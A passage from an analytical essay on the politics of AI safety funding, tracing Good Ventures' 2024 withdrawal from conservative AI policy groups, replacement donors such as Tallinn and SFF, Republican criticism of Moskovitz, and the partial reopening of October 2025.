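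Nonpartisan groups also paid for work in Republican states. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) describes campaigns by Encode AI and the Secure AI Project for three bills, introduced by Republicans in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee, that would require AI companies to publish safety plans. The two groups spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska between January and mid-March 2026, and Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of the Utah sponsor. The philanthropies of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar have funded Encode. The Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists 2025 grants from Tallinn of $383,000 to the project and $516,000 to Encode.

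| Source of the money | Recipient or project | Amount | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | Institute for Family Studies | $550,000 | 2025 | AI and the family |
| Tallinn, through SFF | Institute for Family Studies | $295,000 | 2026 | General support |
| Tallinn, through SFF | Encode AI and Secure AI Project | $899,000 | 2025 | General support of nonpartisan groups |
| America First Policy Institute | "Winning the AI Race" | $10 million over three years | November 2025 | Conservative AI policy in general |
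| Alliance for a Better Future | Its own campaigns | At least $10 million planned | 2026 | Lobbying and advertising |
| Public First Action | Republican candidates | $15 million planned | July 2026 | Advertising and polling |

It is harder to say who funds Humans First, a conservative-led group that published an "America First AI Policy" platform in October 2026. *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) describes it as an advocate of stronger safeguards. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, a hostile commentary, alleges that two employees of the Center for AI Safety incorporated the group. If so, people from the existing AI safety field helped start a conservative-facing group, but the allegation does not establish how much money the center or its donors provided.

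Established conservative foundations are harder to find among the donors. The Daily Signal's *AI Claims Political Neutrality* mentions one, the Lynde and Harry Bradley Foundation, in its account of FAI's finances, but any support it gave may not have been for AI work.

### Whether the new money replaced the old

Most of the large sums in the table paid for activities Good Ventures had not funded. As Todd had pointed out, a private foundation cannot contribute to political campaigns, so Public First Action's spending on Republican candidates did not replace anything Good Ventures had withdrawn. The Alliance for a Better Future planned to spend its money on its own campaigns, which would be of limited help to a researcher at a conservative think tank who wants two years to study how the government should respond if companies lose control of an AI system. The work Good Ventures had supported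 at FAI was closer to that kind of research.

The sums for think tanks are much smaller. Tallinn's 2025 award to FAI and FLI's grant to the Institute for Family Studies total about $1.33 million, more than two and a half times the roughly $510,000 a year that FAI had been receiving from Good Ventures. In dollar terms, then, other donors more than covered the one loss that grant records confirm.

But AI safety philanthropy was growing quickly, and Good Ventures' support for conservative groups might have grown with it. Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants rose from about $168 million in 2024 to $409 million in 2025. At that rate, the $510,000 would have grown to about $1.24 million. If Tallinn and FLI had still given the same amounts, conservative think tanks would have received nearly twice as much in 2025 as they did from those two donors alone. This is probably close to an upper limit,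 because the 2024 figure may leave out policy grants, which would exaggerate the growth, and Tallinn might have given FAI less if Good Ventures had stayed. More money would also have helped only if there were enough good people to hire, which Muehlhauser doubted.

The replacement money also came late. Good Ventures made its final payment to FAI in July 2024. The America First Policy Institute announced its initiative in November 2025, the Alliance for a Better Future launched in March 2026, and Public First Action's Republican project began in July 2026. In the meantime, a new administration had taken office and written its AI Action Plan, and the House had voted to stop states from regulating AI. Littlejohn and his allies worked against that proposal through a group chat, without an organization of their own. Paid staff would probably have made the work easier, although the Senate still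 rejected the proposal 99 to 1.

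## How the funding looks to Republicans in Washington

While conservative groups looked for new donors, many Republican officials and conservative writers thought that the money for AI safety came from a small circle around Moskovitz, and some stressed that he gave to Democrats. Good Ventures' withdrawal could have strengthened that view, because it left the field's largest funder with fewer conservative grantees to point to. But the officials and writers who made this argument most prominently did not mention the withdrawal, and the criticism began months before it. Any evidence that the withdrawal made Republicans more suspicious is indirect.

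### The couple's political giving

In September 2016 Moskovitz pledged $20 million to Hillary Clinton and Democratic groups to help defeat Donald Trump and other Republicans. Fortune (2016) reported that, by CNN's count, the pledge would make him the third-largest donor of that election. *DustinBucks* (Schleifer 2024), an article for the news site Puck, put Moskovitz's spending against Trump in the 2020 election at up to $100 million. The Daily Signal, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that he gave $38 million in 2024 to Future Forward, a political committee supporting Kamala Harris.

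Most published totals cover only Dustin Moskovitz's political contributions, not those of his wife, Cari Tuna. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, described the couple's combined contributions as overwhelmingly Democratic, based on data from the campaign-finance tracker OpenSecrets. LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, lists some of Moskovitz's recipients but doesn't give years. They include Future Forward ($46.89 million), Priorities USA Action ($6 million) and Senate Majority PAC ($3.5 million), all of which support Democrats.

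*The $43 Billion Machine*, a 2026 report by the conservative Bull Moose Project, puts Moskovitz's political donations at $135 million and finds that none went to Republicans. The figures for 2016, 2020 and 2024 add up to as much as $158 million. The 2020 estimate may therefore be too high, or may include spending that the Bull Moose Project did not count, but neither would change which side the money supported.

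Moskovitz seems to have been less prominent in the AI-related part of the 2026 midterms. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to groups competing over AI policy, lists Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei and Ripple co-founder Chris Larsen among the backers of the AI safety committees, but not Moskovitz. Moskovitz could still have given to the Democratic Party or to committees with other interests. Political committees had until December 3 to file post-election reports, so any total for the year would be provisional.

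In the June 2024 forum discussion of the exits, Moskovitz mentioned "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work". He called that work a "stressful side hustle" and said he had hoped it wouldn't recur. He accepted the anxiety, though, and did not give it as a reason for leaving any cause. Fear of retribution would also be a strange reason to drop conservative think tanks, since a donor who expects trouble from a Republican administration has some incentive to keep grantees who could speak up for him.

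After Trump returned to office, an adviser to the president attacked Moskovitz by name, but the administration took its harshest measures against Anthropic. Trump barred federal agencies from using the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, according to the Bull Moose Project. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in 2021. In 2025 he transferred his stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

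### Criticism before the withdrawal

Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a Billionaire-Backed Network of AI Advisers Took Over Washington* in October 2023, eight months before Good Ventures announced its exits. Much of the argument was about the Horizon fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, said it did not direct fellows to particular congressional offices and now operated independently of Open Philanthropy. He did not answer when asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy replied that many of its AI policy grantees didn't share its worries about catastrophe, and it denied that its funders were trying to make money.

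The Daily Caller News Foundation article also covered Horizon, and added that Moskovitz and Tuna had donated to Democrats. It is undated but quotes an August 2023 announcement about fellows starting work that summer, so it probably appeared that year. If so, conservatives were already connecting AI safety staff in Congress to a Democratic donor while Good Ventures was still funding FAI.

In December 2023 a congressional committee questioned the National Institute of Standards and Technology about the outside groups it planned to work with on AI safety. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* identifies RAND as a prospective partner. RAND, a research organization, had helped with President Biden's executive order on AI and had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity.

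Senator Ted Cruz, the top Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, opened his own investigation in July 2024. He asked four agencies about the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets outside organizations pay the salaries of people on temporary assignment to the government. Technology executives had helped fund dozens of science jobs in the Biden administration through the program, according to Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* (2024). The White House had announced that agencies had completed every action the executive order required but had hired only 150 people for AI roles. Cruz suspected that agencies had relied on outside staff for the rest of the work, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*.

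One of Cruz's letters, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), is dated July 1, seventeen days after Good Ventures' announcement. The letter cites the 2023 Politico story, and the public did not hear until the autumn that the exits might include conservative groups, so the timing is weak evidence of a connection. Cruz named Moskovitz, as the Washington Examiner later recalled, but his complaint was that large technology companies were shaping AI policy from inside the government to hurt their competitors. In September he asked RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, to explain RAND's role in drafting the executive order and to list its relevant federal grants and contracts, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024).

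By the time the withdrawal took effect, Republicans had already objected to Moskovitz's political donations and his influence over government staff, so it can't have started the criticism.

### What critics have said since

The objections intensified after Trump returned to the White House. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats*, an unnamed former Trump administration official complained in October 2025 that Anthropic and its backers had put more than $175 million into Democratic campaigns. The official also thought the company's alignment with effective altruism conflicted with Trump's plans for rapid AI development.

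David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the most direct attack on Moskovitz the next month. He claimed that a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had caused public distrust of AI, and named Moskovitz and the convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried among its funders. In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) traces the claim to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI risk and called Open Philanthropy "by far" their largest donor. Sacks' charge was about the amount of money and what it had bought, and did not depend on Moskovitz's party affiliation.

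In April 2026, the Washington Examiner reported that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown think tank, had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Matheny, the center's founding director, joined the Biden White House and hired Ben Buchanan, one of the center's senior staff. Buchanan helped design restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged Trump to keep. The Examiner raised a possible conflict of interest but conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan said he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The article mentions Moskovitz's politics only in a photo caption about his calling Trump divisive and dangerous in 2016.

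The Bull Moose Project focused its report on the donors' partisanship. It put Moskovitz "at the center" of a network of effective altruist donors and people connected to Anthropic, and calculated that they had given a combined $611 million in political donations, 99.8% of it to Democrats. It also treated the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute as front groups for these donors. The *New York Post* repeated the report's figures, and Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* called the *Post*'s coverage deceptive.

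In September 2026 several AI company leaders called for slower development, and the administration responded by attacking effective altruism. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that its under secretary Emil Michael called the movement's ideology "pretty dystopian". Forlini (2026) recounts in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that Hegseth accused effective altruists of trying to force the military into submission. In *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) describes a social media effort that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

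A memo on effective altruism by a political adviser to Trump also circulated in the White House that month. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the memo's main target was Amodei. The adviser accused effective altruists of caring more about shrimp than families and more about "possible machine minds" than Americans. The memo also named Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, who is married to Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy. Both siblings have said they aren't effective altruists.

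| Date | Critic | Cites Moskovitz's party? | Cites his share or amount of funding? | Cites the withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Former Trump official | Only the Democratic giving of Anthropic's backers as a group | No | No |
| November 2025 | David Sacks | No | Yes | No |
| April 2026 | Washington Examiner | Only in a photo caption | Yes, for the Georgetown center | No |
| May 2026 | The Daily Signal | Yes | Yes, for FAI | No |
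| 2026 | Bull Moose Project | Yes | Yes | No |
| September 2026 | Hegseth and Michael | No | No | No |
| September 2026 | Trump adviser's memo | No | No | No |

From 2023 to 2025, critics who traced the funding usually focused on Open Philanthropy, but by September 2026 they were often more interested in Anthropic. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier 2026) presented organizations that warn about AI as beneficiaries of the company's allies.

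### Whether the withdrawal made things worse

These critics probably didn't know that Good Ventures had withdrawn. If they had, they could have said that the largest donor to AI safety refused to fund conservatives, a charge harder to answer than a list of his campaign contributions. The Bull Moose Project had every reason to make that charge but built its case on his political donations instead. The Daily Signal reported both of Good Ventures' grants to FAI without noting that the second was an exit grant.

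Even if Republicans had known about Good Ventures' two grants to FAI, the grants might not have mattered much next to Moskovitz's political giving. They were worth $976,000, less than 1% of the $135 million in donations that the Bull Moose Project counted. Renewing the grants would not have made him look like a bipartisan donor.

The White House memo is another reason to doubt that critics follow Good Ventures' decisions closely. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding shrimp welfare and declined to start funding work on digital minds, yet two years later Trump's adviser was using both causes against the whole movement. In the original forum discussion, a commenter pointed out that most of the previous year's bad press concerned work Good Ventures was keeping, especially on AI risk. Moskovitz agreed that there would still be a lot of negative attention but said he belonged to the "less is less"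 school of public relations. He may have gained some personal distance from shrimp welfare and digital minds, but the wider movement did not.

Republicans also had reasons unrelated to Good Ventures to see AI safety as left-leaning. Forlini reports that about 70% of effective altruists in a 2024 survey placed themselves on the left. She also attributes the administration's attacks to its opposition to AI regulation, which it fears would help China and could hurt the stock market. Officials with those concerns would probably have attacked AI safety groups regardless of who funded them.

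The best argument that the withdrawal did some harm is that it left the field less able to answer Republican critics. When Fortune asked about Sacks' claims, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson said that leaders across the political spectrum shared its view of AI's risks, and that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work". The spokesperson did not name a conservative grantee. An organization currently funding several conservative think tanks could have named them, and some of their staff might have defended it to other Republicans without being asked.

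Republicans may also have heard about the withdrawal privately. FAI's managers knew they had lost a funder, and the organization has ties to people who have worked for Trump. A rumor that AI safety's main donor avoided conservatives could have spread through Washington without reaching print. The withdrawal could plausibly have deepened suspicion this way, but nobody has documented that it did.

### The dilemma over conservative groups

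A conservative organization that accepts Moskovitz's money gives its rivals something to use against it. In May 2026 The Daily Signal examined three organizations, including FAI, that were advising Anthropic on how its AI model Claude should handle elections. The article described FAI's $976,000 as coming from an organization backed by a "major Democrat donor", almost two years after Good Ventures made its final payment.

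The same article includes evidence that would make it hard to portray FAI as a front for one Democrat, though FAI's president, Zach Graves, still had to answer the charge. It reports that the Bradley and Sarah Scaife foundations, both conservative, each gave FAI more than $300,000 a year in 2023 and 2024. Together they gave more each year than the roughly $510,000 of Good Ventures' money that FAI appears to have been spending. Graves said that no single funder supplied more than 10% of FAI's revenue, and that FAI influenced its funders' thinking about AI rather than the reverse.

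If Good Ventures avoids conservative groups, its grants go to nonpartisan organizations, whose staff are mostly left-of-center, and to openly progressive ones. A Republican who looks at its grants database then has a good reason to see AI safety as the other party's project. Habryka's complaint that the funder was polarizing AI policy also covered organizations that never applied, but the list of grantees is enough to create this impression even if nobody changes their behavior.

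Support for nonpartisan groups that work with Republicans is only a partial remedy. When the Washington Examiner published *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also recruited fellows. The headline still presented the program as a way for effective altruists to gain influence. Balanced placements did not prevent this criticism, but the program remained useful because Republican offices kept accepting its fellows.

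Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) responded to the dilemma in its October 2025 appeal to other donors by making the case for "identifiably right-of-center funders." It compared them to the European funders who suit groups working on European policy. On this view, Good Ventures may help a conservative think tank by leaving other donors to fund it.

The argument is strongest for an established organization with other programs. Suppose a conservative think tank has a $5 million budget and accepts $500,000 from Good Ventures for AI policy. If Republican offices discount all its work by 10% because of the association, the think tank loses $500,000 worth of influence, as much as the grant paid for. The discount also applies to its work on taxes and energy, which gets none of the money. Its managers could reasonably refuse the grant even if they trusted the donor.

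A new group that works only on AI, by contrast, has no other programs to protect and may not exist without the grant. Even a discount of 10% or half would leave it with some influence, which it can't have if it never opens. Good Ventures would therefore do the most damage by not funding conservative founders who had no other donor, and its absence would also be hardest to see there.

The appeal also doesn't justify Good Ventures contributing nothing. A conservative group could take perhaps a tenth of its budget from Good Ventures and the rest from conservatives. Critics would still find the grant, as The Daily Signal did with FAI, but the group could answer them as Graves did. This arrangement would also partly address the complaint about polarization, since Good Ventures would have conservative grantees.

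FAI's experience gives less support to Open Philanthropy's case. The benefit depends on conservative donors replacing the one who leaves, but the AI safety money that followed came from Tallinn and then from Moskovitz himself, neither of whom is identifiably right-of-center. Bradley and Scaife were already FAI donors before the exit, so their support wasn't a response to it. If another donor from the same movement replaces a left-leaning one, the conservative group gains little credibility and has to spend time raising the money.

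Open Philanthropy published the argument sixteen months after the exits, in an appeal for new funders. Good Ventures had not made this argument when it announced the exits; at the time, Moskovitz cited his own energy, convictions and sense of responsibility. The argument may be a sound reason for a left-leaning foundation to keep its distance from some conservative groups, but it is not good evidence of why Good Ventures did so.

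### How far the field depends on one patron

Good Ventures is by far the largest philanthropic donor to AI safety, but it is an exaggeration to call it the field's only patron. Weiss-Blatt, Sacks' own source, also named Tallinn and Buterin among the main funders. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the groups on her map were "more fragmented and less sinister" than she and Sacks suggested. He also thought the wealth of some people who worry about AI was no argument against the worry.

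Several donors are independent of Good Ventures but belong to the same intellectual circle, so they do little to persuade a Republican who objects to that circle. Donors with different politics are more persuasive. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican committee, and $5,300 to Senator Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee, according to Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*. Shultz is skeptical that Brown's politics have changed, because his few earlier donations had not gone to Republican candidates and the new ones coincided with Anthropic's attempts to win over the Trump administration.

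Some groups that want stronger safeguards have their own funders. Anthropic had given Public First Action $40 million by the election, according to Gage. Guardrails Alliance, which raised $11.7 million according to Curi, gets money from AI company employees and teachers' unions. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, got its known AI safety money from Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute.

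The Alliance for a Better Future is a more doubtful example. Its platform calls for tougher AI rules, but Gage describes a conservative group of that name as pro-AI and allied with the industry's main political network. Her description is hard to reconcile with the platform and could easily confuse a Republican trying to identify conservative supporters of AI safety.

The donors are also likely to become more varied, though not necessarily in ways that satisfy conservatives. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient Giving as a favorite of Anthropic executives and says it will probably be a main channel for their philanthropy. The Bull Moose Project says the network has already spent $5.9 billion, of which Coefficient Giving accounts for $3.9 billion, or about two-thirds, across all its causes. The network has pledged another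 $37.8 billion, and the Bull Moose Project expects Anthropic's founders to provide tens of billions. If they do, Moskovitz will be one large donor among several, and critics who dislike Anthropic will be able to object to its founders' money as well.

The evidence that AI safety money doesn't lean Democratic is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't come from a single patron. Public First's network backed candidates from both parties in the 2026 midterms. Of those Gage lists, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. Tomorrow Together, a committee whose leaders included a veteran of Harris' 2024 campaign, campaigned against six candidates close to the AI industry. All six were Republicans, and all six lost, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Republicans who kept their seats have a more recent reason to distrust AI safety money than anything Good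 Ventures did in 2024.

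## The partial reopening of October 2025 and the grants since

On October 1, 2025, Good Ventures loosened some of the limits it had announced sixteen months earlier. Berger, then chief executive of Open Philanthropy, announced the change in a comment under the original forum post. He wrote that Good Ventures was now open to considering "a wider range of recommendations in right-of-center AI policy", though it would judge them case by case. It was also open to supporting work on digital minds and to considering proposals in a couple of smaller areas, such as macrostrategy.

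The commitment to digital minds was firmer than the one to conservative policy work. Good Ventures had never funded digital minds before, and Open Philanthropy was already working out which program should handle the subject and whether to invite applications. Berger mentioned no such plans for conservative policy work. He also said nothing about the rationality community, invertebrates or wild animals.

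Berger did not explain the change. Good Ventures became more open to several unrelated subjects at once, so it is more likely to have loosened its restrictions generally than to have changed its mind about conservatives in particular. Republicans had taken control of Washington since the exits, which made conservative contacts more valuable, but that would not be a reason to start funding research on digital minds.

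The update supports part of Habryka's account of the limits, which included all three areas Berger named. But Berger did not say how strict the limits had been, or whether a group working in one of these areas had also lost funding for its other projects.

### "Not a huge update"

Berger wrote that he didn't think any of the changes was "a huge update" in practice, because Open Philanthropy was working with more donors. He still wanted to hear about the most promising projects and expected to find money for them, whether or not they suited Good Ventures.

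That view is reasonable for an adviser with several donors but less convincing for an applicant, because other donors supplied only about a fifth of the money that Open Philanthropy directed in 2025. A conservative founder previously limited to that fifth could now ask for a share of the rest, which would be a large change if Good Ventures often approved such requests.

It was unclear how often Good Ventures would approve proposals. Berger hoped to develop "clearer parameters" for its interests over time, so staff did not have them yet. Muehlhauser had called the boundaries fuzzy in 2024 and said they might shift. They had shifted, but founders still couldn't tell from Berger's comment which proposals were likely to succeed.

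Judging proposals case by case also takes up the foundation's limited attention, and Berger did not withdraw Open Philanthropy's higher bar for grants that required that attention. An eligible conservative proposal could therefore still be at a disadvantage against a routine technical research grant, which Tuna and Moskovitz could approve without much thought.

### The article published a day later

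On October 2, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, published its appeal for more AI safety donors. It told them that some conservative groups capable of influential and helpful AI policy work "may not be a good fit for Good Ventures". This is compatible with Berger's comment, because Good Ventures had agreed to consider a wider range of conservative proposals, but not all of them. It might now fund a conservative think tank's research on AI security and still refuse to support a group that campaigns for policies Moskovitz opposes.

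The statements also had different purposes. Berger was telling people in the field that they could bring him more ideas. The appeal was meant to persuade new donors that Good Ventures had left good projects unfunded, and it partly relied on the argument that conservative groups do better with conservative funders. The passage may also have been drafted before Good Ventures changed its position, although it mentions that the kinds of work outside the foundation's scope had "gradually shifted over time".

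Together the statements establish that Good Ventures had been limiting its support for right-of-center AI policy before October 2025. Muehlhauser had already admitted this, but Berger volunteered it as head of the organization. Neither statement supports the claim that Good Ventures refused anything even slightly right of center, or shows whether the limits were the reason FAI lost its funding.

### Looking for new grants

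Berger promised only to consider grants, so the test is whether Good Ventures has since funded AI policy work by any conservative group in the United States. That is hard to establish from outside. Manifund counted 226 AI safety grants, worth about $400 million, on Coefficient Giving's public pages for 2025, but did not know how much the organization had given in unpublished grants. The average public grant was about $1.8 million. FAI's first grant was less than a third of that, so a similar one would barely affect the totals. Three-quarters of 2025 had also passed before the update.

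The donor's identity also matters, because Coefficient Giving could recommend a conservative project to a donor other than Good Ventures. A grant from that donor would show that Coefficient Giving was finding money for conservatives, as Berger said it would, but not that Good Ventures had become more willing to fund them.

FAI itself does not seem to have received a new grant soon after the update. The Daily Signal's total of $976,000, published seven months later, covers only the 2023 grant and the 2024 exit grant. The outlet was looking for links to Moskovitz, so it would probably have included a newer grant if it had found one. Good Ventures could still have approved one without publishing it.

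If Good Ventures funded no conservative founders in 2026, a shortage of money would be a poor explanation. Manifund expected Coefficient Giving to spend $1 billion on AI safety that year, and a grant the size of FAI's first would be about 0.06% of that. Conservative founders could also test the new policy by applying to Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance proposals, which stayed open until late January 2026. More likely explanations would be that few applied, staff found the proposals weak, or the foundation remained reluctant.

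### Moskovitz joins Tallinn's grant round

Moskovitz's 2026 giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is much better documented. SFF credits 70 of the 115 awards in its main round to "Jaan Tallinn & Dustin Moskovitz" and lists two amounts for each award. The second amounts are Moskovitz's and total $29.03 million, about 46% of the money in the round.

The round gave out more money than applicants had reason to expect. When it opened, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) estimated that $20–40 million would go out across the main round and three smaller themed ones, including $14–28 million in the main round. Tallinn's share exceeded the top of the main round's range by about $6 million, before counting Moskovitz's. SFF had been looking for additional donors. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) set out how twelve evaluators would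 have spent more than Tallinn was providing, so that other donors could fund what he did not.

SFF's list names the charity that receives each award but not the account that pays, so Moskovitz's money could have come from him personally or from a charitable vehicle he controls. All his awards were for general support of a charity or a named project. None included a matching pledge, though some of Tallinn's did.

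The awards to conservative organizations and to groups in or near the rationality community were uneven:

| Recipient | Description | Tallinn, without matching pledges | Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation | Conservative think tank | $254,000 | $785,000 |
| Institute for Family Studies | Conservative think tank | $295,000 | None |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Runs LessWrong and Lighthaven | $178,000 | $3,011,000 |
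| Eisenstat Research Program | Research hosted by MIRI | $65,000 | $435,000 |
| AI Impacts | Research hosted by MIRI | $112,000 | $239,000 |
| Alignment of Complex Systems | Research group in Prague | $730,000 | $622,000 |
| Center for Applied Rationality | Rationality training | $5,000 | None |

Lightcone, which Good Ventures had stopped funding two years earlier, received Moskovitz's largest award of the round. The $3.01 million was more than a tenth of everything he gave and slightly more than the two-year award Open Philanthropy had recommended for Lightcone in 2023. It would cover about a year of Lightcone's spending at its reduced level.

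FAI received about 2.7% of Moskovitz's money, the same share it had received of Tallinn's in 2024, so Moskovitz was proportionally as generous to the think tank as a donor who had never dropped it. Tallinn was the only donor to Pronomos Capital Management, which received $250,000 for work unrelated to AI policy, on self-governing jurisdictions, an idea popular with libertarians.

Moskovitz may have left some groups for Tallinn to fund because his own foundation was already supporting them. GovAI and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, both large Open Philanthropy grantees in 2025, got nothing from him through SFF. But he gave $542,000 to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and was also an Open Philanthropy grantee.

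### How much of this was his own choice

SFF's evaluators do much of the choosing, and they were short of time in 2026. One of them, Zvi Mowshowitz, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that they had more than 200 applications to consider. SFF expects each evaluator to spend about 30 hours on a round, which comes to about nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz had always spent longer than SFF asked, sometimes several times as long, and still felt "starved for time". He also wrote that the round had more money and much better projects than earlier ones.

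Moskovitz is unlikely to have studied all 70 groups himself. The list includes small awards for an applied mathematics conference and a history of Leverage Research, along with $1.9 million for two organizations working to extend human life. He probably relied on evaluators he trusted, and could have given little thought to a $785,000 award to FAI. The $3 million award to Lightcone is harder to explain that way, because of its size and his public disagreement with Habryka.

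SFF's method of dividing costs gives a rough estimate of how much Moskovitz added for FAI. Habryka's new grant platform, Lightcone Commons, uses the same basic method, which his *Lightcone Commons* (2026) explains. When two donors want to support the same group, they share the cost in proportion to their total giving. If one wants to give more than the other, that donor pays the rest alone.

Tallinn supplied about 54% of the 2026 round. If SFF applied this rule simply, his $254,000 was his share of the first $470,000 for FAI, and Moskovitz paid the other $216,000 plus $569,000 that Tallinn did not want to give. On this estimate, Moskovitz raised FAI's income by about $569,000, more than twice the increase that a comparison with its 2025 award suggests. The true figure could be quite different, because both men also delegate to evaluators and the process splits costs at that stage too.

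SFF publishes Moskovitz's name beside every award he helps to pay for, so a critic could blame him for a grantee's opinions more easily than if the grant had come from an independent endowment. Giving through SFF therefore does not solve the problem that had discouraged him from endowing an independent grantmaker.

It does save him time. Habryka advised donors on the new platform to spend about ten hours reading evaluations if they planned to rely on evaluators they didn't already know, and about fifty if they wanted to choose organizations themselves. Moskovitz said he had less attention to spare than money, so this is an attractive way for him to fund a wide range of groups. It may explain why he could support Lightcone and FAI again while Good Ventures was still deciding on conservative proposals one at a time.

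### Working with Habryka again

Moskovitz also agreed to take part in Lightcone Commons. In July 2026 Habryka tentatively listed him for about $5 million in the first round, and $10 million over the first year if that round went well. Donors could withdraw before the end. Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that other donors matched it, so Moskovitz's contribution would also supply half of the required match.

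Donors pay a 3% fee to the platform and 2% to the evaluators whose advice they follow. If Moskovitz gave $5 million, he would pay Habryka's organization, which runs the platform, $150,000 before any discount for large donors.

Lightcone Commons criticizes funders who "aggressively police the associations and reputations of their grantees", a complaint close to the one Habryka had earlier made about Good Ventures. On its platform, no donor can block another's grant, and evaluators may recommend any organization. But each donor keeps full control of their own money and can exclude whole categories of recipients. Habryka's announcement includes no political condition on Moskovitz's contribution. It refers applicants who want to understand Moskovitz's priorities to a recent essay about his giving and to Coefficient Giving's published grants.

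A conservative policy group could apply on the same terms as anyone else, though it might struggle to find an evaluator to support it. The seven evaluators Habryka had confirmed for the first round included himself, Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, and the head of the Long-Term Future Fund. Most were well known in AI safety or the rationality community, and none was known mainly for work in conservative politics.
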